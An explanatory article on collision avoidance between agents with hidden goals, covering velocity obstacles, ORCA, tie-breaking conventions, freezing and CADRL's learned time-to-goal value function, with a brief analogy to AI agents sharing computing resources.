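# Collision avoidance between agents with hidden goals as a model for AI systems that share an environment

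## What problem do agents with hidden goals face when they share a space?

Collision avoidance is the branch of robotics that studies how moving bodies can reach their destinations without touching one another. Delivery robots on a pavement and self-driving cars at a junction both face this problem. The problem is hardest when the robots have no common controller and no radio link, so each must rely on what its own sensors detect about the others. Researchers call each robot an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Pedestrians and AI models that use software tools are also agents in this sense.

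Two disc-shaped agents, A and B, are travelling on paths that cross at a right angle. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used crossings like this as a test in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with agents of radius 0.3 metres that prefer to travel at 1 metre per second. In this example, A and B have that size and speed, and each is 3 metres from the crossing. A can measure B's position, velocity and size, but not its destination. If B's destination is beyond the crossing and neither agent reacts, the two touch after about 2.6 seconds. To pass safely behind B, A must reach the crossing about 0.85 seconds late. That delay is A's extra time to goal, the time an agent takes beyond that of a straight path at its preferred speed. But if B's destination is 1 metre short of the crossing, B will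 stop there and A can drive straight through without delay. A's sensors return the same readings in both cases for the first two seconds.

A's best move also depends on how B responds to A. If both slow down by the same amount to let the other pass, they still arrive together and collide a little later. People routinely solve this at doorways by having one person change pace just enough for the other to go first, but robots find it harder. In *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, a survey of robots in doorways, corridors and similar tight places, Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025) observe that two agents with equal roles and equal information can deadlock or swerve back and forth unless some rule breaks the tie.

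### States, rewards and values

Much of the vocabulary for such decisions comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. In Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent and its environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step the agent receives a state, a description of the situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and a new state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

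The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run, so a good action may bring no immediate reward. A discount factor between 0 and 1, usually written γ, reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying them by γ for each step of delay. Everett, Chen and How (2018) set γ to 0.97 for their robots in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. With that setting, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it is delayed by five steps and about 0.74 if it is delayed by ten.

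A value function gives the expected discounted future reward for an agent that follows a particular policy from a given state. If a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and loses a little for a collision, then as long as it stays clear of others, only the time it still needs to arrive lowers the value of its state. A value function that mainly reflects how soon the agent will reach its goal is called a time-to-goal value function.

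The textbook theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A's view of B does not, because where B goes next depends on a destination that A cannot measure. B's earlier movements may give some evidence of that destination. For example, a driver who has been edging left for several seconds probably wants to turn left, but a single snapshot of the car would not show this. The formal problem therefore lets an agent base its action on everything it has observed so far.

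### The formal problem

Chen and colleagues write each agent's state in two parts, $\mathbf{s} = [\mathbf{s}^o, \mathbf{s}^h]$. Every other agent can measure the observable part $\mathbf{s}^o$, which has two numbers for position, two for velocity and one for radius. Only the agent itself knows the hidden part $\mathbf{s}^h$, which consists of the two coordinates of its destination, its preferred speed and its heading angle. Heading is hidden because, as Everett and colleagues note, a flat laser scanner makes it easy to estimate where people are and how fast they move, but much harder to tell which way their bodies face. "Hidden goal" is a convenient name for the whole hidden part, since the destination matters most. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) still uses this split, giving a model the positions and velocities of its peers and a blank value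 in place of their goals.

With a tilde to mark anything that belongs to the neighbour, the problem for one agent is to find the policy that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,t_g \mid \mathbf{s}_0,\ \tilde{\mathbf{s}}^o_0,\ \pi,\ \tilde{\pi}\,\right]$$

subject to three conditions:

$$\lVert \mathbf{p}_t - \tilde{\mathbf{p}}_t \rVert \ \ge\ r + \tilde{r} \quad \text{for all } t$$

$$\mathbf{p}_{t_g} = \mathbf{p}_g$$

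$$\mathbf{v}_t = \pi(\mathbf{s}_{0:t},\ \tilde{\mathbf{s}}^o_{0:t}), \qquad \mathbf{p}_{t+1} = \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{v}_t\,\Delta t$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $t_g$ | the time at which the agent reaches its goal |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | the expected value, an average over what the agent does not know |
| $\mathbf{s}_0$, $\tilde{\mathbf{s}}^o_0$ | the agent's own full state at the start, and the observable part of the neighbour's |
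| $\pi$, $\tilde{\pi}$ | the agent's policy and the neighbour's policy |
| $\mathbf{p}_t$, $\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_t$ | the positions of the two agents at time $t$ |
| $\mathbf{v}_t$ | the velocity that the agent's policy selects at time $t$ |
| $r$, $\tilde{r}$ | their radii |
| $\mathbf{p}_g$ | the position of the agent's goal |
| $\Delta t$ | the length of one time step |
| $\mathbf{s}_{0:t}$ | the record of a state from the start up to time $t$ |

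The first condition requires the centres of the two discs to stay at least the sum of their radii apart at every moment, which is 0.6 metres for A and B. The second requires the agent to end at its goal. The last two describe motion. An action is a velocity, and the new position is the old one plus that velocity times the length of the step. The neighbour moves in the same way under its own policy $\tilde{\pi}$, with the roles of the two agents swapped. Each policy takes in the agent's own full state but only the observable part of the other's, so neither A nor B knows the other's destination.

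With more than two agents, the neighbour's state becomes a list of neighbours' states, and the separation condition applies to every pair, which means 45 pairs for ten agents.

The objective is to minimise one agent's travel time, and it does not include B's delay. The separation condition protects B from being hit but not from having to take a long detour. A policy that drives straight at the goal and relies on everyone else to move aside could therefore score very well.

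Chen and colleagues concede that the optimal solution is difficult to find, but they value the formula because it shows the assumptions behind each practical method. The most common assumption is reciprocity, which means that every neighbour follows the same avoidance policy as the agent itself ($\pi = \tilde{\pi}$). Under this assumption, B's decision rule is known but its goal is still hidden. Everett and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a pedestrian's decision rule could not predict the pedestrian perfectly, because it would not know the destination.

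Designers can also assume less. The crudest method treats every neighbour as stationary and replans fast enough to keep up when it moves. A slightly better method assumes that each neighbour will keep its current velocity. Neither accounts for a neighbour that reacts. Reciprocity does, but it assumes that the neighbour follows the rule. That assumption fails for a non-cooperative neighbour, which does not adjust its behaviour to avoid others and may be indistinguishable from a cooperative one by its position, velocity and size at a given moment.

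### A central planner, messages or observation alone

The difficulty of the problem depends on who decides and what they know. With a central planner, every agent reports its goal to one computer, which plans all their paths and sends back commands. Nothing relevant is hidden, and the planner can weigh one agent's delay against another's. Chandra and colleagues rate this arrangement highly effective for moderate numbers of robots in structured places.

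Its weakness is computation. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (2015) examines robots that move along a network of fixed points, with four possible aims: minimizing the total arrival time, the last arrival time, the total distance or the longest distance any robot travels. All four are NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Finding a workable set of paths is largely a solved problem, but finding the best set is hard. The four aims also conflict, so even a planner with complete information and unlimited time would need someone to tell it whose delay matters.

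Agents that exchange messages can avoid the single large calculation. Two robots about to meet can settle the conflict between themselves without involving the rest of the team. This scales better, but it requires a reliable channel and a common language. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) shows progress on the channel. Its robots learn what to send one another, and they keep avoiding collisions in simulation when messages drop out. The method still assumes a common language. All the robots have the same dynamics, type of policy and communication protocol, and differ only in size, goal and current state.

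In the third arrangement, which the formal problem above describes, agents only observe each other. Sometimes this is because a radio has broken, but often there was never a communication channel, as when a robot meets a pedestrian. Everett, Chen and How (2021) add in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that physical limitations often make it impractical to communicate intentions explicitly. Agents that only observe need no shared infrastructure, but they have more conflicts and a higher risk of deadlock.

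### Reacting to the present or planning ahead

For agents that only observe, designers have mostly chosen between two families of method. Reaction-based methods apply a rule to the agents' current positions and velocities, ignoring history and looking one step ahead. Among the velocities that avoid a collision, the rule selects the one closest to the agent's preferred velocity, which points straight at its goal. The best-known such rule is ORCA, or optimal reciprocal collision avoidance. These rules need only the observable part of each neighbour's state, and a computer can evaluate them very quickly. They do not try to infer where B is going. If B turns, the agent detects the change at its next sensor reading and applies the rule again.

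Reactive methods are short-sighted, so an agent may dodge left and find a second later that it should have slowed down. Two agents that keep correcting for each other can also oscillate. *NavThinker* (2026), which presents a system for robots in crowds, still describes reactive methods as efficient but prone to freezing or oscillating where people are dense. A decade of faster hardware has not fixed this, because the problem is how far ahead these methods look.

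Trajectory-based methods plan whole paths. The simpler ones forecast where each neighbour will go and then route the robot around those forecasts, assuming that its movements won't affect anyone else's. In a crowd, the forecast paths can cover so much of the floor that no safe route remains and the robot stops, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Real crowds make room for people to pass, but these forecasts don't account for that. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), a survey, treats the main distinction in the field as whether methods predict first and then plan, or couple the two so that the robot's predictions of others' movements depend on its own plan.

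In the coupled version that Chen and colleagues describe, the agent first infers the neighbour's hidden state from its observed path. It then plans paths for them both as a central planner would, using inferred goals instead of reported ones, and follows its own part of the joint plan. The resulting paths often take everyone less time. But the agent has to guess information that a central planner would receive, and a wrong guess produces a plan that the neighbour has no reason to follow. Forecasts also become unreliable within a few seconds, so the agent must repeat both steps at each new sensor reading.

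This kind of anticipation now looks feasible for small groups, although Chen and colleagues called it "computationally prohibitive" in 2016. *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) estimated other drivers' objectives from their movements and updated its plan 40 times a second in simulated traffic. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (Liu, Peters and Alonso-Mora, 2022) ran a comparable method in real time on physical robots.

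The remaining difficulty is the growth in computation, because a planner that is unsure of its neighbours' intentions has to consider several possibilities for each. In an intersection test, *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) multiplied the number of possible agent types by five. Computation time rose 28-fold to 164-fold for three existing solvers, and three-fold to five-fold for two versions of the paper's new method. Better algorithms have reduced this growth, but they still need someone to list the possible intentions.

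Chen and colleagues proposed a way for agents to look ahead without the computation that planning requires as they move. The agents learn a time-to-goal value function in simulation beforehand, so a moving robot only has to look up how promising each possible next position is. Everett and colleagues count this as a third category, alongside reacting and planning.

### AI agents in a shared environment

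The work above concerns bodies in physical space, but AI agents that run on behalf of different people now share environments too. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave AI agents requests from several users who all drew on one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In one setup, a single coordinator received every user's request. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In the last, the separate agents could not message each other. These setups match, in order, the central planner, the communicating robots and the robots that only observe.

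The hidden part of the state also has a counterpart in AI systems. An AI agent's instructions come from its own user, and other agents may see only their effects, such as a new file or a process that takes up memory. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that runs out of disk space because of another agent's finished download, and points out that an agent can't tell who owns a task just from being able to disrupt it.

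Other parts of the formula have no obvious counterpart in software. Two robots are a measurable distance apart, and dividing distance by speed gives the shortest time in which a robot could arrive. It is unclear what would correspond to the 0.6 metres between two software tasks, or how an agent would estimate how much time an unfamiliar agent's task still needs. Reciprocity is also uncertain, because different companies build the agents and different users instruct them. The two problems may be similar enough that estimating time to goal would keep AI agents from damaging each other's work, or the similarity may end with the three arrangements.

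## How does reciprocal collision avoidance work without communication?

Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages if they all follow the same rule and the rule uses only what each can measure about the others. The standard example is ORCA, which Chen and colleagues trace to *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha, 2011).

### The velocity obstacle

Whether A and B collide depends on how A moves relative to B. Suppose B stands still and A has all the motion, at the relative velocity $\mathbf{v}_A - \mathbf{v}_B$. Now shrink A to a point and enlarge B to a disc whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The agents collide if the point enters the disc. The velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities for which this happens within a chosen time horizon $\tau$:

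$$VO^{\tau}_{A|B} = \{\, \mathbf{v} \ :\ t\,\mathbf{v} \in D(\mathbf{p}_B - \mathbf{p}_A,\ r_A + r_B)\ \text{ for some } 0 \le t \le \tau \,\}$$

Here $D(\mathbf{p}, r)$ is the disc of radius $r$ centred on $\mathbf{p}$. *PORCA* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2018), which presents a robot scooter that drives through crowds, describes the set as a cone on a graph of velocities, with two straight sides that just touch the enlarged disc. The cone's tip would be at zero velocity, but it is cut off because a very slow approach would take longer than $\tau$ to end in a collision. Navigators in ports were using the same geometry by 1903, and roboticists gave it its present name in 1993.

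In a head-on meeting, A and B, now with a radius of 0.5 metres each, come into view of each other 4 metres apart. Each moves at 1 m/s and uses a horizon of 4 seconds. Their relative velocity is 2 m/s, so if neither reacts they touch after 1.5 seconds. The sine of the angle between each side of the cone and the line joining the agents is the combined radius divided by the distance, which is 1/4. The smallest change that takes the relative velocity out of the set, called $\mathbf{u}$, therefore has a magnitude of 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 m/s. It is almost all sideways, with 0.48 m/s across the line and a reduction of 0.125 m/s in the closing speed.

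If A makes this whole change and B carries on, their centres pass exactly 1 metre apart. That works well when B is an obstacle that never reacts. But if B runs the same program, it makes the whole change too, and they are set to pass 1.9 metres apart. At the next sensor reading, A finds that B's swerve is enough by itself, so A goes back to its straight line. B does the same, and they are on a collision course again. *Velocity Obstacle for Polytopic Collision Avoidance for Distributed Multi-robot Systems* (2023) says the plain method oscillates unnecessarily because it ignores how the other robot reacts.

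An intermediate method, the reciprocal velocity obstacle, took into account that the neighbour would do part of the avoiding. This stopped the oscillation for two robots, but according to *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014), larger groups still oscillated until ORCA addressed the problem.

### Half of the change each

ORCA gives each agent half of $\mathbf{u}$ as a minimum. Let $\mathbf{n}$ be the direction, of length 1, that points straight out of the velocity obstacle at the nearest point of its boundary. A may choose any velocity $\mathbf{v}$ that satisfies

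$$\left(\mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u})\right)\cdot \mathbf{n} \ \ge\ 0$$

and B may choose any velocity that satisfies

$$\left(\mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}_B - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u})\right)\cdot \mathbf{n} \ \le\ 0$$

Each condition is linear, so it permits all velocities on one side of a straight line in the graph of velocities. Subtracting the second condition from the first shows why half of $\mathbf{u}$ from each agent is enough. The new relative velocity must lie at least as far in the direction $\mathbf{n}$ as the old relative velocity plus $\mathbf{u}$. No part of the velocity obstacle extends that far, so the agents cannot collide within $\tau$ if they hold their new velocities.

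From the permitted velocities, each agent takes the one closest to its preferred velocity:

$$\mathbf{v}_A^{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{v}\ \text{permitted}} \lVert \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{v}_A^{\text{pref}} \rVert$$

In the head-on meeting, A and B each change velocity by 0.25 m/s. They move sideways in opposite directions at 0.24 m/s and lose only 0.06 m/s of forward speed. Their centres pass exactly 1 metre apart.

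A and B don't need to send each other $\mathbf{u}$. B measures the same relative position and velocity as A, with the signs reversed, and both agents use the same rule, so B's calculation gives $-\mathbf{u}$.

The geometry allows unequal shares, as long as they add up to the whole. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) uses the same constraint with an adjustable share, and ORCA is the case where that share is 0.5. Luo and colleagues assign more of the avoiding to a pedestrian who is very close to a vehicle, because a vehicle cannot move sideways.

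With several neighbours, A calculates one line for each and looks for the best velocity that satisfies them all. This is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. An efficient implementation can handle thousands of neighbours in milliseconds, according to Martinez-Baselga and colleagues. In a dense crowd, the lines may leave no permitted velocity. A then takes the "least unsafe" velocity, which breaks the constraints by as little as possible, but it is no longer guaranteed to avoid a collision.

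The straight lines also rule out some safe velocities. In the head-on case, A's line commits it to one side of B, although passing on the other side would be just as safe. Davis, Karamouzas and Guy (2019), in *NH-TTC*, criticise ORCA and related methods for being too conservative in this way, especially where space is tight.

Luo and colleagues explain that ORCA can start its calculation from either the current or the preferred velocities of the two agents. But a neighbour's preferred velocity depends on its hidden goal, so an agent that only observes has to use the current one. As a result, in the right-angle crossing where B's destination is 1 metre short of A's path, A would begin to give way as if B were going to cross. A would return to its preferred velocity only after it sensed B slowing down.

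### Ties and conventions

In a perfectly head-on meeting, the relative velocity lies midway between the two sides of the cone, so the smallest change to reach either side is the same size, 0.5 m/s. If A picks one side and B picks the other, they can swerve to the same side of the line between them. Their sideways movements then cancel out in the relative velocity, and they collide almost as soon as if they had done nothing.

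| What A and B do at the start | Distance between centres at the closest point of the paths | Result if neither adjusts again |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reacts | 0 m | Collision after 1.5 s |
| Both change by 0.25 m/s, to opposite sides of the line | 1.0 m | They just pass |
| Only A changes by 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m | Collision after 1.6 s |
| Both change by 0.25 m/s, to the same side of the line | 0 m | Collision after 1.6 s |

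Agents therefore need a convention for breaking ties as well as a rule for avoidance. When A and B face each other, "turn right" works because it sends them to opposite sides of the line between them, whereas "turn north" would send both to the same side. Running the same program in every agent doesn't prevent collisions if the program breaks ties by map direction instead of the agent's own heading.

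Reciprocity doesn't determine which convention agents should use. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that left-handed and right-handed rules resolve conflicts equally well, and that human customs differ between countries.

Ships have had to agree on a rule for which way to turn. Under Rule 14 of the international collision regulations, quoted in Steamship Mutual's *COLREGS Rule 14 Head-On Situation*, two power-driven vessels that meet head-on must each turn to starboard (right). A crew with any doubt about whether the meeting is head-on must assume it is. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Rule 1501:47-2-14* is nearly identical but begins "Unless otherwise agreed", which lets captains who can talk to each other agree on something else.

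Robots also face the problem that the clause about doubt addresses. If B is 10 centimetres off A's line, the two possible changes are no longer equal. One is about 0.45 m/s and the other 0.55 m/s, so both agents choose the smaller and pass safely. But if the true offset is 2 centimetres, a 3-centimetre error in A's measurement is enough to make A and B choose the same side. A convention therefore needs to cover near ties as well, because exact ties almost never occur.

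Conventions can also prevent head-on meetings. In the Strait of Dover, authorities introduced traffic separation schemes, which keep ships going in opposite directions in separate lanes. The International Maritime Organization's summary *COLREG* cites a study that found 60 collisions there between 1956 and 1960 and only 16 in a comparable period twenty years later. Collisions rose sharply in areas without such schemes, so a general improvement in shipping is less likely to explain the fall.

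A convention also has drawbacks. In their survey, Chandra and colleagues find that a right-hand rule gets robots out of deadlocks but can be unfair to some of them and send them on less efficient routes.

In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), four-legged robots that met on a narrow bridge learned to keep right, although their training objective did not reward it. Such conventions may not carry over to other kinds of agent. In the 2017 experiments by Chen and colleagues, two identical simulated agents learned to pass on the right, but two agents with different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The direction depended largely on how training began and which random encounters it included, so two companies that trained their robots separately could end up with opposite conventions.

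### What replanning can and cannot repair

The table shows the collisions that would happen if neither agent adjusted again. Real agents measure and recalculate many times a second, which corrects some mistakes.

If only A gives way, its first change leaves the centres set to pass 0.5 metres apart, half a metre too close. At the next reading, A calculates a new $\mathbf{u}$ and again makes half of the change. With ten readings a second, the predicted distance grows to 0.75 metres, then 0.87, then 0.94. The shortfall halves at each step, so A soon does nearly all of the avoiding, and a small safety margin on the radius covers the rest. With one reading a second, A's second change raises the predicted distance only to about 0.75 metres, and the agents touch after 1.7 seconds, before a third reading.

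Davis and colleagues prove a more general version of this for their method, in which the penalty for a predicted collision grows without limit as the collision gets closer in time. Their robot is certain to avoid collisions as its planning rate approaches infinity, provided that a safe control exists and the computer has time to find it. The robot can accept a plan that predicts a collision in the distant future because it will have many chances to replan.

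Two agents that keep choosing the same side cannot avoid each other by taking more readings. After both swerve north, for example, each still sees the other coming straight at it. If both repeat their choice, they drift north together until they collide, and if both switch, the same happens to the south. People get stuck this way in corridors, and Johnson (2019) calls it a reciprocal dance in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*.

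A and B can end the dance by choosing sides at random. If they do this at every reading, the probability that their choices match four times in a row is 1 in 16. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues note that methods based on velocity obstacles usually break ties by adding arbitrary noise to the neighbour's measured velocity. Their version reduces the noise to zero as a collision gets closer, so it does not disturb the final manoeuvre.

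Random choices take time, which heavy vehicles may not have. ORCA assumes that an agent can change velocity instantly. Pedestrians nearly can, so a reciprocal dance is only a nuisance for them, but for a car it can end in a crash. Johnson simulated a driver who held the throttle fully open towards a stationary cyclist while an automatic system tried to prevent a collision. The system braked whenever its simplified model predicted too little room to stop, then returned control to the driver, so the car's speed rose and fell repeatedly. The car still hit the cyclist, even though the model assumed weaker brakes than the car had. When Johnson tightened the limits on the driver's commands as the car got closer, it stayed slow and stopped before reaching the cyclist. The cyclist never moved, so the simulation did not test reciprocal avoidance, but it does show that frequent replanning cannot make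 up for a wrong estimate of stopping distance.

A and B also tie at the right-angle crossing, because they would arrive together, but there they must settle who goes first. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, 2026) presents a method for crossing paths that needs no convention. The robots stay on their paths and change only their speed. A robot due slightly earlier speeds up, and one due slightly later slows down. As a conflict becomes urgent, each change strengthens the next, so even a tiny difference in arrival times soon produces a clear order. The paper proves that groups of any size will settle on an order without deadlock, given sufficient sensing range and quick enough responses. Two robots that meet head-on cannot get past each other by changing speed, so the method leaves those encounters to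 path replanning.

### Freezing and long detours

Sinhmar and colleagues observe that a series of actions, each safe when the agent takes it, can still end in deadlock.

If A and B see each other from far away in the head-on meeting, they avoid a collision but never get past each other. With a horizon of 4 seconds and a closing speed of 2 m/s, their relative velocity enters the velocity obstacle when they are 9 metres apart. At that distance, the nearest part of the boundary is the cut-off end of the cone, so the smallest change is to slow down slightly. Both do so and stay on the same line, which leaves them with the same choice at the next reading. At a distance of $d$ metres, ORCA permits a closing speed of $(d - 1)/4$ m/s, which is 0.75 m/s at 4 metres and falls towards zero as they get closer.

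Luo and colleagues call this the freezing pedestrian problem. Real pedestrians keep up their speed and step around each other. To imitate them, PORCA gives each simulated pedestrian a level of patience, which falls when the pedestrian moves at less than a fifth of the preferred speed. As patience falls, the method penalises slowness more heavily, by up to ten times, until a detour scores better than waiting. The pedestrian still needs a way to choose which side to turn to.

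Larger groups can freeze too. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, placed nine simulated agents around a circle, each with its goal on the opposite side. In the run they illustrate, the ORCA agents yielded to one another and stopped. Their own method trains agents to choose a side for each neighbour before working out the detailed movement. They describe the choice with a winding number, which measures how far the direction from one agent to another rotates as they pass:

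$$w = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_k \Delta\theta_k$$

Here $\Delta\theta_k$ is the change in that direction during step $k$. A complete head-on pass turns the direction by about half a circle, so $w$ is close to +½ or −½, and its sign shows the side on which the agents pass. In the illustrated run, this method got all nine agents across efficiently. It still relies on reciprocity, because every agent runs the same trained program.

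Even when agents get past each other, ORCA can make one of them take a long detour. Chen and colleagues, who criticise such rules as short-sighted and prone to oscillation in their 2016 paper, show two ORCA agents on conflicting paths. One keeps pushing the other aside, so the second follows a large arc to its goal. A test with four agents produces similar arcs. Chen and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the fault, so the cases do not show how common it is.

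The arc arises because the permitted velocity closest to the preferred one is often a slight turn away from the neighbour. Slowing down to pass behind would differ more from the preferred velocity now but could save several seconds later. ORCA doesn't account for that saving because it compares only the current differences. In the same encounter, Chen and colleagues' learned value function led the agent that had been pushing to slow down and pass behind the other.

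## How does an agent learn to estimate its time to goal?

To tell when slowing down now would save time later, an agent has to estimate how long the rest of its journey will take after each possible move. In their 2016 paper, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to make this estimate and called the method CADRL, for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training program tunes until the outputs match a set of examples. The CADRL network takes a description of one agent and one neighbour and outputs one number, the value of that situation for the agent.

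### What the network takes in

The joint state has 14 numbers, nine from the agent's own state and five that it can measure about its neighbour.

Some of the numbers describing a scene are redundant, because moving or rotating the whole scene changes several of them but not the best action. Chen and colleagues therefore redraw every scene in an agent-centred frame, with the agent at the origin and its goal straight ahead. The agent's position is no longer needed and its goal becomes a single distance, which leaves 11 numbers. The network also receives four numbers calculated from these, such as the distance between the two agents, so it has 15 inputs.

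In the right-angle crossing, suppose that A's goal is 8 metres away and B approaches from A's right. A's network receives these inputs:

| Input | Value for A |
|---|---|
| Distance to own goal | 8 m |
| Own preferred speed | 1 m/s |
| Own velocity (two numbers) | 1 m/s forward, 0 sideways |
| Own radius | 0.3 m |
| Own heading, its cosine and its sine (three numbers) | 0°, 1, 0 |
| Neighbour's velocity (two numbers) | 0 forward, 1 m/s to the left |
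| Neighbour's position (two numbers) | 3 m ahead, 3 m to the right |
| Neighbour's radius | 0.3 m |
| Sum of the two radii | 0.6 m |
| Distance between the two centres | 4.24 m |

B's destination is not in the table, so the inputs are the same whether B will cross A's path or stop 1 metre short of it.

The network is small, with three hidden layers of 150, 100 and 100 units and about 28,000 weights. Chen and colleagues found that a network with twice as many units per layer produced similar paths but took twice as long to run, which matters for a robot that queries the network dozens of times for each decision.

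### Rewards for arriving and keeping clear

The agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches its goal and loses 0.25 if it collides. It also pays a penalty for passing within 0.2 metres of the neighbour without touching it. Every other step earns nothing. The 2016 paper prints the reward for a near miss as

$$R_{\text{near miss}} = -0.1 - \frac{d_{min}}{2}$$

where $d_{min}$ is the smallest gap, in metres, between the edges of the two discs during the next time step. No part of the reward charges the agent for taking longer, so only discounting favours an early arrival.

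The near-miss penalty appears to contain a sign error. As printed, it grows with distance, so an agent already inside the 0.2-metre margin could reduce its penalty by moving closer to its neighbour. If the minus sign before $d_{min}/2$ were a plus, the penalty would shrink steadily with distance and reach zero at the edge of the margin. The 2018 version by Everett and colleagues has a plus sign, but it multiplies the distance by 0.05 instead of 0.5, so the penalty barely changes within the margin.

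| Gap between the edges | 2016 formula as printed | 2016 formula with a plus sign | 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 m | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 m | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.095 |
| Just under 0.2 m | −0.20 | almost 0 | −0.09 |

Readers cannot tell from the published results which formula the training program used. All three formulas penalise every gap below 0.2 metres, and any of them could produce the average gap of 0.199 metres that the trained pairs kept.

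### Learning from ORCA, then from self-play

Each training example pairs a joint state with the value that the network should output for it. For an agent that arrives without incident, this training target is

$$y = \gamma^{\,t_g \cdot v_{pref}}$$

where $t_g$ is the time the agent still needs to reach its goal, $v_{pref}$ is its preferred speed and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The exponent is the distance the agent could have covered at its preferred speed in that time. Chen and colleagues include the speed because otherwise a slow agent's values would be very small. With it, an agent that prefers 0.5 m/s and one that prefers 1 m/s have the same value when both are 8 metres from their goals with a clear path.

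Chen and colleagues first used ORCA to simulate 500 trajectories, which gave them about 20,000 training examples. Each trajectory includes the time when the agent arrived, so the program can label every earlier moment with the time that remained. The program then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and these labels. This step took 9.6 minutes.

The network copies ORCA's travel times but not its moves, so an agent that picks the move with the best estimate may choose a different move from ORCA. Even at this stage, some of the agents reached their goals sooner than ORCA agents did. They were also too cautious, and in one test they left more than 0.4 metres between them when 0.2 would have been enough.

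Self-play then refines the estimates. The simulator creates random encounters between two agents that both use the current network. To keep the agents trying alternatives, half of their moves are random at first, and this share falls to a tenth over 400 episodes. The program adds the results to a store of past experience and trains the network on random samples from it. The target for each state now combines the reward that followed with the value of the next state. An older copy of the network estimates that value, so the target doesn't shift with every adjustment. Chen and colleagues also subtract a penalty when an agent arrives quickly while its neighbour is badly delayed.

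The values of the test scenes settled after about 800 episodes, and the whole training run took less than three hours. Chen and colleagues repeated the training with three different sets of ORCA recordings, and the travel times differed by less than 5%.

Self-play also builds reciprocity into the estimate, because the network learns how long a journey takes when the neighbour runs the same network. The estimate may therefore be wrong for a neighbour that doesn't run it.

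### Reading a value in seconds

For an agent that will certainly arrive without a penalty, rearranging the training target converts a value $V$ into a time:

$$t_g = \frac{\ln V}{v_{pref}\,\ln \gamma}$$

The extra time to goal is the agent's time to goal minus the time for a straight path, which is the distance to the goal divided by the preferred speed.

Chen and colleagues do not state their discount factor, so this example uses the 0.97 that Everett and colleagues chose in 2018. If A is 8 metres from its goal, prefers 1 m/s and has a clear path, its value is $0.97^8$, or 0.78. If B is nearby and the network outputs 0.70, the formula gives 11.7 seconds to the goal, an expected delay of about 3.7 seconds. For an agent that is also 8 metres away but prefers 0.5 m/s, the same 0.70 means a delay of 7.4 seconds, so converting the value into a delay requires knowing the agent's preferred speed.

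This reading is inexact, mainly because collision penalties also lower the value, so a low value can reflect a likely delay or a risk of collision. Suppose A has a 92% chance of arriving after 8 seconds with no delay and an 8% chance of an immediate collision that ends its run. The average reward is again about 0.70. The formula would still give a delay of 3.7 seconds, although A will either arrive on time or crash.

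The network also has to average over what it cannot observe. The correct value is about 0.76 if B is going to cross, because A loses roughly a second by passing behind it, and 0.78 if B is going to stop short. The network receives the same inputs in both cases, so training pushes its output towards an average of the two values, weighted by how often each outcome occurred in similar training encounters. If the agent meets a different mix of neighbours after training, its estimates will be too high or too low.

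Small errors in the output also matter. Near a value of 0.78, an error of 0.01 changes the estimated time to goal by about 0.4 seconds, which is as large as many of the delays that Chen and colleagues measured.

### Choosing a velocity by looking one second ahead

To turn values into movement, CADRL uses one-step lookahead, which means that the agent predicts the next state for each option and compares the values of those states. It first averages the neighbour's velocity over the past half second, which smooths out brief wobbles, and assumes that the neighbour will keep this velocity for one more second. It then considers 35 velocities of its own, 25 from a fixed set and 10 random ones. For each, it calculates where both agents would be after that second and picks the best according to

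$$\mathbf{a}_t = \arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \left[ R(\mathbf{s}^{jn}_t, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma^{\,\Delta t \cdot v_{pref}}\, V(\hat{\mathbf{s}}^{jn}_{t+1}) \right]$$

where $\mathbf{s}^{jn}$ is the joint state, the hat marks a prediction and $\Delta t$ is one second. The agent repeats the calculation, which takes 5.7 milliseconds with one neighbour, at each sensor reading.

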